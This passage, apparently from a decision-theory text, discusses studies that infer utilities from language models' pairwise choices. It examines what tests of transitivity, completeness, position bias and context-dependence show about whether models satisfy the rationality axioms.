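Researchers have recently started to infer utilities from the choices of AI language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict how often a model would pick $x$ over $y$, they calculated

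$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

and took the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. They chose the averages and variances that best fitted the model's answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

This is good evidence that the larger models' answers are close to transitive, but weaker evidence for Completeness, because the models couldn't answer "neither". A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between everything. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, we would need a test like adding $100 to the Fabergé egg. The utility differences also come from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, which need not match the risks it would take to get that outcome.

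The result also depends on how much inconsistency we tolerate. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models rank seven moral principles in a single order, using two standards. One requires a model's choices to agree with the order at least half the time for each pair, and the other requires at least 90% agreement. A model that favours one principle over another 60% of the time can meet the first standard but not the second.

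In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models strongly favoured the option in one position, first or second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. A habit of picking the first option tells us little about which task a model prefers, though, as Wang and colleagues reply, a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it.

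Utilities that predict a model's answers may not predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94.4% of their other choices between outcomes. But according to Wang and colleagues, the same study found no reliable way to use these preferences to make the models perform better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

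*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models rank countries differently depending on the context in which people use the models, and so criticizes the idea that a model has one stable set of utilities. A defender of that idea could treat the context as part of the outcome, as defenders of Independence do with Allais's example. Each context could then have its own consistent ranking, but we couldn't use the ranking from one context to predict choices in another.

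So the axioms can describe a model's answers to one kind of question quite well without describing its behaviour in general. Neither result shows how an agent *ought* to choose. Many people make Allais's choices, and defenders of Independence say those people are making a mistake. Anyone who dismisses violations this way can't then treat obedience as support for the axiom as a norm. Capability and coherence could be linked because both result from the same training, so the link doesn't establish that coherence is useful. Even if coherence helps these models with their tasks, an agent with other goals, or with less time and memory, would need a separate reason to want it.
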